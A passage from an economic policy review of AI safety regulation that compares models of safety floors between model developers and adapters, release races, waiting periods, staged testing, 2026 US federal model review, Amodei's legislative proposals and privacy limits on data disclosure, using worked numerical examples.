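Laufer and colleagues prove that as long as the developer and the adapter each get part of the revenue, some weak safety floor on the adapter lowers safety. The range of harmful floors depends on how the firms divide the revenue. If the developer receives 20 percent, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 lower safety. If it receives 80 percent, the range starts at about 0.30.

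The firms might also renegotiate their shares once they know the floor, which would make backfiring rarer and milder but not eliminate it. In the paper's proof, they choose the division that maximises their joint profit. With a floor of 0.49, the developer's share rises to about 88 percent and it invests 0.245, so the adapter no longer makes all the investment in safety. Final safety still falls to 0.49. But under this bargaining, only floors above about 0.44 backfire. For floors between 0.375 and 0.44, the firms do better by giving the developer a smaller share, which removes its reason to cut safety.

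A later version of the paper lets both firms invest in performance as well as safety. At least with the cost formulas used there, a safety floor can backfire whenever the market would reward some investment in both. If performance costs and earns as much as safety does in the example, the adapter's profit from performance lets it take on more safety work. The developer can then leave all the safety work to the adapter for floors up to 0.75, though floors above 0.5 still make the product safer than no rule would.

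Under the same formulas, even a strict safety floor on one use of AI can make other uses less safe. Suppose the developer serves a healthcare company, a law firm and a bank on the terms used above. With no floor, it invests 0.75, because it collects half of the extra revenue from all three, and each product reaches a safety level of 1. A floor of 1.2 on healthcare alone holds that product at 1.2 whatever the developer invests. The developer then considers only what its investment earns from the other two firms and cuts it to 0.5, so the legal and banking products fall to 0.75.

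### Why both firms can gain from a rule

With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the final product, safety doubles and both firms earn more than with no rule. But the firms can't reach this outcome just by promising to invest 0.5 each. Once the developer has invested, the adapter earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise and 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. The adapter would therefore break its promise, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer foresees this and invests only 0.25.

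This happens because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues call a law that binds both firms a commitment device because it solves this problem by making the firms' promises credible. In the example, floors up to a final safety level of 1.5 leave both firms better off than no rule, provided the floors require equal work from each.

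For both the developer and the adapter to benefit, the law has to set floors for both. A floor of 0.5 on the developer alone lowers its payoff, because the adapter still adds only 0.25. A floor of 1 on the adapter's product alone reduces the adapter's payoff to zero. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the commitment problem could explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. But the developer earns 0.414 when a floor of 1 binds only the adapter, compared with 0.25 when floors bind both, so its call for regulation is better evidence of a shared benefit if it accepts a floor on itself.

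A private contract could also require each firm to reach a certain level of safety. The later version acknowledges that firms could sign more complex contracts than a simple revenue share. If courts can measure safety well enough to enforce a legal floor, they may also be able to enforce a safety requirement in a contract. The argument for a law is stronger when a developer supplies thousands of adapters, because negotiating and checking a separate safety clause with each would be expensive.

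A developer floor can prevent backfiring without being strict. If the law requires the developer to invest the 0.25 it would have invested anyway, the developer can no longer cut its investment when a floor binds the adapter. A weaker developer floor may not be enough. For example, if the floors are 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the product, the developer cuts its investment to 0.1 and final safety drops to 0.45.

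### A market where floors do not backfire

Tsoy models one developer that supplies several competing adapters, such as the travel agencies mentioned earlier. The developer first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each adapter then bargains with it over a fee, adds its own safety data, and finally decides how much to sell. The AI model reduces an adapter's operating costs, but its mistakes cost the adapter money through fines or a damaged reputation.

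More safety data makes accidents less likely, with diminishing returns. In a simple case of Tsoy's formula, an adapter's cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + √*n*),

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the importance of accidents, *k* is the number of examples the adapter collects, and *n* is the number the developer collects. The square root reflects the assumption that general data are less useful for a particular task. Here, 1,600 of the developer's examples help an adapter as much as 40 of its own.

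Suppose an adapter's safety level is *k* + *n*, where *k* is the contribution of the developer's data and *n* is the number of examples the adapter collects. Its total accident costs are 10,000 divided by that level, and each example costs 1. The sum of these costs is lowest at a safety level of 100, so the adapter collects 60 examples if the developer's data contribute 40, and 90 if they contribute only 10. The product is equally safe in both cases, even though the developer does less in the second.

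Suppose also that there are four adapters, each paying a flat subscription fee, and that bargaining splits the gain from using AI equally. Each adapter saves 200 by using AI, before paying for accidents, safety data and the fee. Each example costs the developer 0.025.

| | No rule | Products must reach 120 | Developer must supply data worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of developer's data to each adapter | 40 | 40 | 60 |
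| Each adapter adds | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Final safety | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Developer's profit | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Each adapter's gain from using AI | 20 | 18 | 30 |

A product floor of up to 100 changes nothing, because adapters reach 100 anyway. A floor of 120 makes them add more data, and the developer doesn't reduce its investment. Tsoy proves that neither a floor on products nor a floor on the developer lowers total safety investment, as long as the firms stay in the market.

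Strict floors can drive the developer out of the market. If products must reach a safety level above about 156, the developer's fees no longer cover its data costs, so it leaves, although each adapter would still gain about 10 from using AI. The developer also leaves if a floor requires it to collect data worth more than 80. In this example, a floor on the developer cannot make products safer, because adapters respond by collecting less data themselves, and the developer leaves before its data alone reach the adapters' target of 100.

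The developer floor saves money because one set of general data serves all four adapters. Raising the data's worth from 40 to 60 increases the five firms' combined profit from 120 to 150. The developer doesn't supply the extra data voluntarily because it pays the whole cost but collects only half of the adapters' savings. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests a subsidy as another remedy. If the government paid half the cost of each example, the developer would supply data worth 80, the level that maximises the firms' combined profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

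### What competition does to safety investment

Competition makes adapters invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. A safer model lowers an adapter's costs, which helps it take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the adapter but not for the industry as a whole.

Tsoy measures how similar the adapters' products are on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5, four adapters reach a safety level of 100. A level of 71 would maximise the industry's profits, and 106 would be best for profits and consumers together, so the market supplies slightly too little safety. At 0.9, where the products are close substitutes, those two levels are 54 and 91, so the market supplies too much. The calculation leaves out the direct harm of accidents to consumers, so it doesn't show that society has too much safety.

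Tsoy adds that harm in an extension and finds that it doesn't always justify more investment in safety. Safer models are cheaper to use, so adapters sell more, and the harm from the extra use can outweigh the benefit of the added safety, as in Ronnen's market.

In Tsoy's model, total safety falls at first as the number of adapters grows, and later rises. Each adapter earns less when there are more of them, so it aims for a lower safety level. But the developer can spread its data costs over more customers, so it invests more. In the example, the developer would do all the safety work once there were ten adapters, and possibly with fewer.

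A per-token fee raises the cost of each sale, so the developer gains less from making its model safer than it would with a flat subscription. With four adapters and a similarity of 0.5, it would supply data worth 35 with a per-token fee, compared with 40 with a subscription. Tsoy also finds that if the developer is made liable for part of the adapters' existing accident costs, it raises its fee to cover the liability and safety stays the same. Adding new liability can increase investment if safety data can prevent most of the accidents, but it also makes AI less profitable.

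In this model, competition between developers lowers the fee that adapters pay, because a rival supplier gives them a better alternative, but it does not change the developer's reward for each improvement. This assumes that adapters find it difficult to switch suppliers. If switching were free, developers would undercut each other until none could recover its costs, as in the market with one fixed safety level.

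### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to costs, bargaining and competition. We can test the role of bargaining by replacing the revenue share in the first example with a fixed fee. The developer invests first, the firms agree on a fee that splits the remaining gain equally, and then the adapter invests.

The adapter now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 0.5 instead of 0.25. The developer still invests 0.25, and final safety is 0.75. A floor of 0.49 has no effect, because the adapter would reach 0.5 even if the developer did nothing. With a floor of 0.9, the developer raises its investment to 0.3 and the adapter adds 0.6. The developer invests more because the fee makes it pay for part of the work it leaves to others. If it invested nothing, the adapter would have to spend 0.81 to earn 0.9, and the developer's half of the gain would be only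 0.045.

The absence of backfiring in the example with a fee depends on both when the firms bargain and what they bargain over. If they bargain over a revenue share after the developer has invested, a floor of 0.49 still backfires, lowering safety from 0.55 to 0.49. An adapter that keeps only part of the revenue has less reason to add safety, so the floor can again force it to add more than it would choose.

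The effect of a floor also depends on the cost formulas. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the adapter adds the same amount of safety however safe the developer's model is, so if the developer does less, the final product is less safe unless a floor forces the adapter to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, adapters make up the difference without a floor. As long as they collect some data of their own, a floor below their target would have no effect, even if the firms shared revenue.

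The disagreement can be explained without competition, because backfiring disappears in the example with a fee, which has only one adapter. Backfiring occurs only if the adapter would not voluntarily make up for a careless developer, and the developer pays too little of the cost when the law forces the adapter to do so.

### What evidence would settle it

Neither study tests these assumptions against real contracts. To test them, researchers would need to know whether adapters pay developers a share of revenue, a flat fee or a price per token, and whether those payments change after a new model comes out. Public price lists for AI models are closer to Tsoy's fees than to a revenue share. But a small adapter that pays a list price doesn't bargain, and the developer may lose little if that adapter's safety costs rise.

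Adapters that switch AI models would provide a second kind of evidence. If an adapter moves to a less safe AI model and spends enough on testing and filters to restore its product's safety, it behaves as Tsoy assumes. If it spends about the same as before and accepts a less safe product, it behaves more like the adapter in the other theoretical model.

The most direct test would study a rule that binds only adapters, perhaps in healthcare. Researchers could measure the safety of the underlying models, without any adapter's changes, before and after the rule takes effect. Testing only finished healthcare products could be misleading, because these might improve while the models used by law firms and banks get worse. Researchers would also have to separate the rule's effect from the many other changes between model generations.

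Until such evidence exists, a regulator that wants a floor on adapters could combine it with a floor on developers at the level they already reach. In the first model, the second floor prevents the developer from cutting its investment. In Tsoy's model, it costs the developer almost nothing because the developer would supply that level anyway. The regulator would need measurements good enough to detect a cut, and would need to update the floor as models become more capable. European and US state rules already place some duties on the largest developers.

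### Catastrophic harm

Neither model covers catastrophic harm well. In both, firms invest in safety because it earns or saves them money, so they may do almost nothing voluntarily to prevent disasters that would mostly hurt third parties. Backfiring is then less of a concern, because a floor cannot displace safety investment that firms were not making. Laufer and colleagues note in the later version of their paper that a rule cannot backfire if, without it, firms would invest only in performance.

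A more serious problem is that, in both models, an adapter's work can replace the developer's. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice about cancelled bookings, since the travel agency can test and correct it. But the agency's filters don't stop someone from using the developer's own chatbot to plan a biological attack.

Both models also assume that adapters can only make an AI model safer. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that further training to improve performance can weaken a model's safeguards, especially when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An adapter could then undo the developer's safety work, by accident or on purpose, and a floor on developers would protect the public only if the safeguards still worked after that training.

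Tsoy's formula is also harder to apply to catastrophes than to minor mistakes. It describes accidents that become steadily rarer as safety data grow. Firms can estimate that curve from minor mistakes, which are frequent, but they have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to estimate how much another thousand examples would reduce the risk.

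## Release races, safety tests and waiting periods

In the markets described so far, developers gain by being safer or cheaper than their rivals, but they can also gain by being first. Early users supply data that improve a model, businesses build software around it, and the developer can use the model to help write the next one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies how these advantages affect when developers release a model whose dangers they don't yet know. In such a market, a safety floor is a test that every model must pass before release.

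### When developers release too early

In the model by Choi and colleagues, two developers can each release an AI model now or in the next period. Each AI model is either safe or dangerous. A safe one earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. A dangerous one causes a catastrophe, after which its developer pays liability and withdraws it. A developer that holds its AI model back can test it on a small group first. Safe models always pass the test, but dangerous ones may pass too. If both developers release at the same time, they share the market and the liability equally, but if one releases first, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

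Suppose each of the two models has a 55 percent chance of being dangerous, and they are so similar that either both are safe or both are dangerous. Liability is 1, tests are perfect, and the first developer to release keeps 80 percent of the market. The table shows one developer's expected profit.

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests first | 0.225 | 0.090 |
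| Developer releases now | 0.260 | 0.175 |

A developer earns more by releasing now than by testing first, whatever its rival does, so both release now. Each earns 0.175, although each would earn 0.225 if both tested first. The chance of a catastrophe when both release now is 55 percent, instead of zero when both test.

Similar models make this race more likely. A head start is valuable only if the rival's model is also safe, because otherwise there is no competitor to keep out. Both models are safe 45 percent of the time in this example, but only 20 percent if their risks are unrelated. With unrelated risks, a developer earns more by testing if it expects its rival to test (0.349 compared with 0.310), and more by releasing if it expects its rival to release (0.299 compared with 0.288). Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by the fear of missing out. A promise to test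 first could prevent it if the rival believes the promise. In the first example, a promise would not be enough, because a developer would still release even if it knew its rival would test first.

### When each developer waits for the other

If tests are unreliable, a developer may learn more from its rival's release than from its own test. Suppose the chance of danger is 65 percent, tests catch 70 percent of dangerous models, and the two models are again either both safe or both dangerous. A developer that lets its rival release first finds out for certain whether its own model is safe. It earns 0.070, compared with 0.025 if both release at the same time. A developer that releases first loses 0.020. So neither releases in the first period, and each earns only 0.009.

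Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the developers would earn more by releasing together. But the chance of a catastrophe is 33 percent when both wait and 65 percent when both release, so waiting is better for society if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 1.1 times the value of a safe model to everyone in one period. They prove more generally that if the two periods count equally and the possible harm is large enough, welfare is highest when nobody releases in the first period.

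### What liability can correct

A developer without rivals would release its model at the best time for society if its liability equalled *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm from a catastrophe and *C* is what users gain from a safe model for each unit of profit. If users gain 3 and a catastrophe causes 8 units of harm, the right liability is 2. The developer receives a quarter of the benefit, so it should bear a quarter of the harm. Full liability would make it hold back some models that are worth the risk.

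With two developers, this liability makes their combined profit highest when welfare is highest, but each still gains by releasing first. In the first example, the correct liability is 1 if the harm from a catastrophe equals a safe model's value to everyone in one period, but both developers still release too early at that level. Liability above about 1.31 would prevent the early releases. It would have no side effects in that example because the tests are perfect, but with imperfect tests it could also keep worthwhile models off the market. For the largest disasters, liability can't rise high enough because a developer can't pay more than it owns.

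*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who are all hurt by a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect when each one chooses to release, which makes fear of a shared disaster a poor substitute for liability. Liability can deter a developer only if it makes the responsible developer lose more than its rivals.

Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for example by supporting models whose weights anyone can download. However, their analysis assumes that developers can withdraw a dangerous model, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Choi and colleagues favour direct regulation where such measures fall short. In the first example, a law requiring every model to pass the test would raise each developer's profit from 0.175 to 0.225 and prevent the catastrophe.

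### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on how much developers spend on safety, a choice that Choi and colleagues leave out. Firms in the model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes an existential catastrophe.

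If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger proportion to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 400 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 50 by continuing (70 − 120), so it would stop. But if four others will continue regardless, a firm that drops out still expects to lose 120. Staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth 14 and reduces its expected loss to 106. The firm stays in because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part, a reason Dziuda also gives in an article by the University of Chicago's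 policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of firms is below this critical number and more likely when it is above. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous. A regulator would struggle to tell whether a market was above or below the critical number, because that number depends on how much firms expect to gain from AGI and lose from a catastrophe.

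Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too. But such commitments are hard to keep. Qi (2026) notes in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals continued.

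### A floor compared with a waiting period

A regulator could require models to reach a minimum level before release, or make developers wait for a fixed time. Qi argues that the minimum level can produce the best possible outcome and that the waiting period makes models worse. The argument about waiting depends on a rule that developers can't improve a model while the regulator reviews it.

In Qi's example, two developers are improving their models, and the first to release gets 70 percent of the market. A model's quality after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*t*). Quality includes safety, and each release harms outsiders by (1 − quality)². Future gains and losses are discounted at 10 percent a year.

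A developer without a rival would release after 2.40 years, when quality is 0.91. With a rival, the first release comes as soon as releasing first is worth as much to a developer as releasing second. This happens after only 0.38 years, when quality is 0.32. Welfare would be highest if both waited 2.64 years.

Qi assumes that both developers release at 0.38 years. But under the stated payoffs, the second developer would earn 0.153 by releasing then and 0.215 by waiting until 2.40 years. The last two rows of the table therefore give welfare for each of the second developer's release times.

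| | No rule | Wait of 0.19 years, model frozen | Floor of 0.47 | Floor of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release (years) | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 2.64 |
| Quality of first model | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Second release (years) | 2.40 | 2.59 | 0.63 | 2.64 |
| Quality of second model | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Welfare | 0.057 | 0.056 | −0.086 | 0.705 |
| Welfare if both release at the earlier date | −0.587 | −0.576 | −0.086 | 0.705 |

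Qi's own figures for the waiting period are much worse. Qi reasons that developers would submit their models 0.19 years earlier to keep the same release date, so quality would fall to 0.17 and welfare to −1.144. This doesn't follow from the model, because the wait postpones the leader's and the follower's revenue equally. Leading still becomes as attractive as following at 0.38 years, so developers submit their models then and release them later, with the same quality as before.

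Letting developers improve a model during the review does not raise its quality either, though Qi expects it to. They could submit an unfinished model at 0.19 years, keep working on it and release it at 0.38 years, as they would have without the rule. A short wait therefore leaves quality unchanged, whether or not the rule freezes the model during the review. A freeze would lower quality if something else fixed the release date, such as a government choosing its supplier on a certain day.

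The floor of 0.93 works very well in this example, but a weak floor can do harm. With a floor of 0.47, the second developer earns more by releasing alongside the first than by waiting until year 2.40, so the public gets two mediocre models early instead of a poor one early and a good one later. Floors between about 0.46 and 0.52 lower welfare for this reason. Qi's conclusion that every floor up to the best one helps is correct only if both developers would otherwise release together.

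Qi also considers a tax equal to the harm from each release. The tax delays the first release only to 0.78 years, because the reward for being first remains. A floor has a further advantage when progress is uncertain, since a developer can keep working until its model is ready. But a floor requires a regulator that can measure quality, and Qi acknowledges that a standard nobody can define precisely may become just another delay.

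### Testing on a limited group first

A waiting period is more useful if it reveals something about a model and the regulator can act on the result. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its model to everyone or must test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

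They prefer this to a tax because developers and regulators may disagree about the risks. Suppose a regulator expects a model to do harm of 10, but its developer expects harm of only 1 and would earn 5 by releasing it. If the developer must pay for any harm, it expects to pay 1 and releases the model. A tax of more than five times the harm would stop the release. But the same tax would make a cautious developer that also expects harm of 10 hold back a model worth 40, because it would expect to pay over 50. No single rate works for both developers, and the regulator can't set separate rates because it can't see what each one believes. The two-stage rule doesn't require this knowledge.

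The test group doesn't have to be very large. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance that a test reveals anything rises with the number of users, but each additional user adds less. If a test on a million users were certain to reveal something, a test on 250,000 might have a 50 percent chance, and a test on 10,000 a 10 percent chance. They cite Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos to a restricted group as a real case of such testing.

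The proposal has two weaknesses. It measures welfare using society's beliefs about risk, so it works badly if the regulator is wrong and the developer is right. It also assumes that harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users. If a single user could build a biological weapon with the model, a limited test could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

### US federal review before release

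On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security adds that a compulsory system would have needed legal authority that the order did not invoke.

Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

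This system is not a safety floor, because developers don't know what level they have to reach. The government reportedly completed its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers therefore can't plan their safety spending around the framework, and outsiders can't tell whether the government withdrew a model because it was dangerous. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports a power to block unsafe models but calls this version arbitrary, and suspects that the government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses played a part.

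The limited release of GPT-5.6 resembles the first stage that Guerreiro and colleagues proposed. Vetted organisations can find errors and security flaws, but they are unlikely to reveal how criminals would misuse the model. The second stage would also need clear criteria for a full release.

The possibility of a forced withdrawal could slow a race by making it less valuable to be first, but only if developers believe that withdrawal depends on how dangerous a model is. If they think it depends on their relations with the government, they have little reason to spend more time on testing.

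A law could also determine who has to prove what. A floor requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough. A law could instead let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model was dangerous. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. In the first example from Choi and colleagues, only a test could show this, and both developers would rather release without one. Under the second kind of law, the government would rarely have the evidence it needed in time.

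### Amodei's proposals

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh calls this a speed limit on AI building AI and reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days.

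This rule differs from the waiting period that Qi studies because it restricts what a developer does with a model internally. It could directly reduce the advantage of being first, since Choi and colleagues count the use of AI to build better AI as one source of that advantage. If the rule cut the share that the first developer keeps in their example from 80 to 70 percent, a developer would gain from releasing at once only when it expected its rival to do the same. Below 61 percent, neither would release without testing.

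The rule would have to specify when the waiting period begins. If it began when a developer declared a model finished, the developer could declare early and keep training, as in Qi's example without a freeze. The rule would be harder to evade if the period began when the model first passed a set capability threshold. The waiting period would also do more good if outside evaluators tested the model during it and the government could extend it.

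A company achieves little by waiting if its rivals do not wait too. A US law could bind every American developer but not those in China, and RANE warns that even the current federal restrictions could help Chinese rivals.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to serve themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that Anthropic should not set the pace of a race it is winning. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

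According to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told Amodei in September to go ahead without anyone else's permission. This advice ignores what a developer loses by slowing down alone. In the first example, a developer's profit falls from 0.175 to 0.090 if it tests while its rival releases. If a law makes both test, each earns 0.225. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

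This shows that a company could sincerely support regulation, but not that it does. In Ronnen's market, the leader also profits from a floor strict enough to drive out its rival. Asking whom each proposal would burden most is more informative. A required wait before using a much stronger model for research would set back the leading developer most, so that proposal is hard to explain as regulatory capture. Risk assessments and resident evaluators are closer to fixed costs, so they would weigh more heavily on a smaller company trying to reach the frontier.

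A rule that keeps out competitors could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Qi finds that a race with fewer developers is safer, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But customers would probably pay more, and a few companies would have more power over an important technology. Even if critics are right that a rule favours the leading developers, that does not show that it makes the public less safe.

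The proposals would be hard to pass into law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees a desire there for stricter rules. But the president, whose administration says it prefers light regulation, could veto any bill.

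## Privacy floors and the European data protection law

A privacy floor differs from other safety floors because it reduces firms' revenue from data as well as raising their costs. In Ronnen's model, a floor helps buyers largely because sellers cut their prices, but many services that depend on data are free and have no price to cut. They have to compete through better features, less use of data or payments to their users.

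### Firms that compete in price and disclosure

Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane (2013), in *Competing with Privacy*, study two firms that offer the same online service. Each firm decides how much of its users' information to disclose to advertisers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sets a price, which can be negative. Suppose a user values the service at *v* and shares an amount *y* of information. If the firm discloses *d* and charges *p*, the user's net benefit is

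*vy*(1 − *y* − *d*) − *p*.

Sharing makes the service more useful up to a point, but disclosure makes sharing less attractive. Each user does best by sharing (1 − *d*)/2, so a firm that discloses more learns less. The firm earns *p* + *dy* from each user.

Suppose users' values are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane solve the cases without a legal limit on disclosure, and their formulas also give the effect of imposing one.

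| | One firm, no rule | Two firms, no rule | Two firms, limit of 0.2 | Two firms, ban | One firm, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.33 | 0 and 0.38 | 0 and 0.20 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Prices | 0.056 | 0.038 and −0.079 | 0.018 and −0.053 | 0 and 0 | 0.125 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.028 | 0.160 | 0.177 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| Firms' profits | 0.167 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.125 |

With no rule, one of the two firms discloses no user information and charges its users, while the other discloses more than a monopolist would and pays its users. Amazon similarly took $15 off a Kindle tablet and $20 off an e-reader in 2013 for buyers who accepted adverts. Advertisers still get only about half as much information as under monopoly, because nearly half of the users choose the private service.

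A limit of 0.2 is a privacy floor that binds only the firm that discloses. As in Ronnen's market, the gap between the two services narrows and the better one becomes cheaper. Every user gains, including the disclosing firm's users, who receive a smaller payment but value the extra privacy more than the money they lose.

The limit hurts the private firm more than its rival, because privacy set it apart. Its profit falls from 0.019 to 0.007, while its rival's falls from 0.020 to 0.016. If being in the market cost each firm 0.01, the limit would drive out the firm that already protected its users completely. The survivor would disclose as much as the law allowed and charge 0.08, and consumer surplus would drop to 0.040. In Ronnen's market, by contrast, the seller with the worst product is the one the floor might drive out.

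A ban on disclosure acts like a fixed level, so neither firm earns anything. Users do very well while both firms stay in the market, but badly once one leaves.

Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane advise caution about restricting disclosure, since some users prefer a cheap service that sells their data. In this example, their advice applies more to a ban than to a mild limit. They also find that stronger competition doesn't always protect privacy. If users become more alike and don't value the service much, firms may disclose more data to fund lower prices.

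### When a limit on disclosure improves a service

The table leaves out investment. Restricting disclosure could make a service worse if data sales pay for its new features. *Privacy Regulation and Quality-Enhancing Innovation* (Lefouili, Madio and Toh, 2023) examines this possibility for a monopolist that charges users nothing and earns all its revenue from disclosing their data. Some potential users don't mind disclosure, while others mind it to differing degrees, and some of those avoid the service because of it.

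A limit on disclosure affects the firm's investment in two ways. Each piece of information earns less, so the firm gains less from features that encourage people to share. But the limit also attracts users who had stayed away, and a new feature earns more when more people use it. Lefouili and colleagues find that the second effect wins if the share of users who care about privacy is above

1 − (lowest privacy cost)/(highest privacy cost),

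where both costs refer to the users who care.

Suppose these costs run from 0.7 to 1, so the threshold is 30 percent. With one set of values for the other terms in their formulas, the firm discloses everything if the law allows it. A limit that cuts disclosure by a tenth then raises investment by about 6 percent if half the users care about privacy, and lowers it by about 6 percent if only a tenth do. In the second case, users as a group are slightly worse off, because the many who don't mind disclosure get a worse service.

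The positive result requires that some users would otherwise stay away. If 80 percent of users in this example care about privacy, the firm chooses to disclose only 69 percent of what it could, and everybody joins. A 60 percent limit on disclosure then attracts no new users and cuts investment by about 13 percent. *Privacy and Quality* (Lefouili and Toh, 2018), an earlier version of the work, found that a limit always lowers quality when everyone already uses the service. The limit can still be worthwhile if better features don't greatly increase how much people share.

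In 2019, Google banned targeted advertising in children's games on Android phones. Kircher and Foerderer (2022), whom Lefouili and colleagues cite, found that firms dependent on advertising then released fewer feature updates. A developer that funds a free chatbot through advertising might respond to a similar restriction in the same way, unless privacy worries are keeping many people from using the chatbot.

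### A floor, a ban, or different rules for different platforms

In these two models, no firm leaves the market because of a privacy rule. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) allows firms to leave and finds that the best rule for users depends on which firms remain.

In the model, several platforms serve a user and can sell the user's data to a buyer, such as an advertiser. Each platform first decides whether to enter and how much random noise to add to the data before selling it. More noise means more privacy. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides whose data to buy.

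Joining a platform is worth 0.5 to the user, and the platform gains 0.5 from serving them. A low-cost platform spends less than 0.5 on the service and can survive without selling data, while a high-cost platform spends more and needs the sales. Fallah and colleagues measure the loss of privacy by how much the data reduce the buyer's uncertainty about the user.

With no rule, the user's net benefit is zero in the paper's main cases, where users care enough about privacy to demand some noise. If the benefit were higher, a platform could add a little less noise, charge the buyer more and still keep the user. Adding platforms helps the buyer but not the user. The platforms' data overlap, so each can charge the buyer only for what its own data add.

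Suppose that if all of the buyer's uncertainty were removed, the user would lose 2 in privacy and the buyer would gain 0.6. One platform spends 0.3 on serving the user and the other spends 0.55. With no rule, the data from either platform alone would remove a third of the uncertainty, and the data from both removes half. The user gains 1 from the two services and loses 1 in privacy. Each platform sells its data for 0.1, which leaves the higher-cost platform a profit of 0.05.

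Now suppose a uniform floor requires enough noise that one platform's data can remove at most a ninth of the uncertainty. The two platforms' data together remove a fifth, so the user's net benefit rises to 0.6. Each platform's data still sell for 0.053, which just covers the high-cost platform's shortfall of 0.05. A ban on data sales would protect privacy completely, but the high-cost platform would leave and the user would have only one service, worth 0.5.

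The user does best if the law bans the low-cost platform from selling data and applies the floor only to the high-cost platform. Both platforms then stay in the market, and only the high-cost one leaks data. The table compares this case with markets where both platforms spend 0.3, or where the data are worth only 0.15 to the buyer.

| User's net benefit | No rule | Same floor for both | Ban for both | Ban for low-cost, floor for high-cost |
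|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low-cost and one high-cost platform | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Two low-cost platforms | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One of each, but data are worth little | 0 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A ban is best for users if every platform can survive it, or if the high-cost platform would stay out under any rule. A floor is better only if it is mild enough to keep a platform that a ban would drive out. In the first market, a uniform floor that let each platform remove only a fifteenth of the uncertainty would drive out the high-cost platform. The other platform would still sell some data, and the user's net benefit would be 0.37, less than under a ban.

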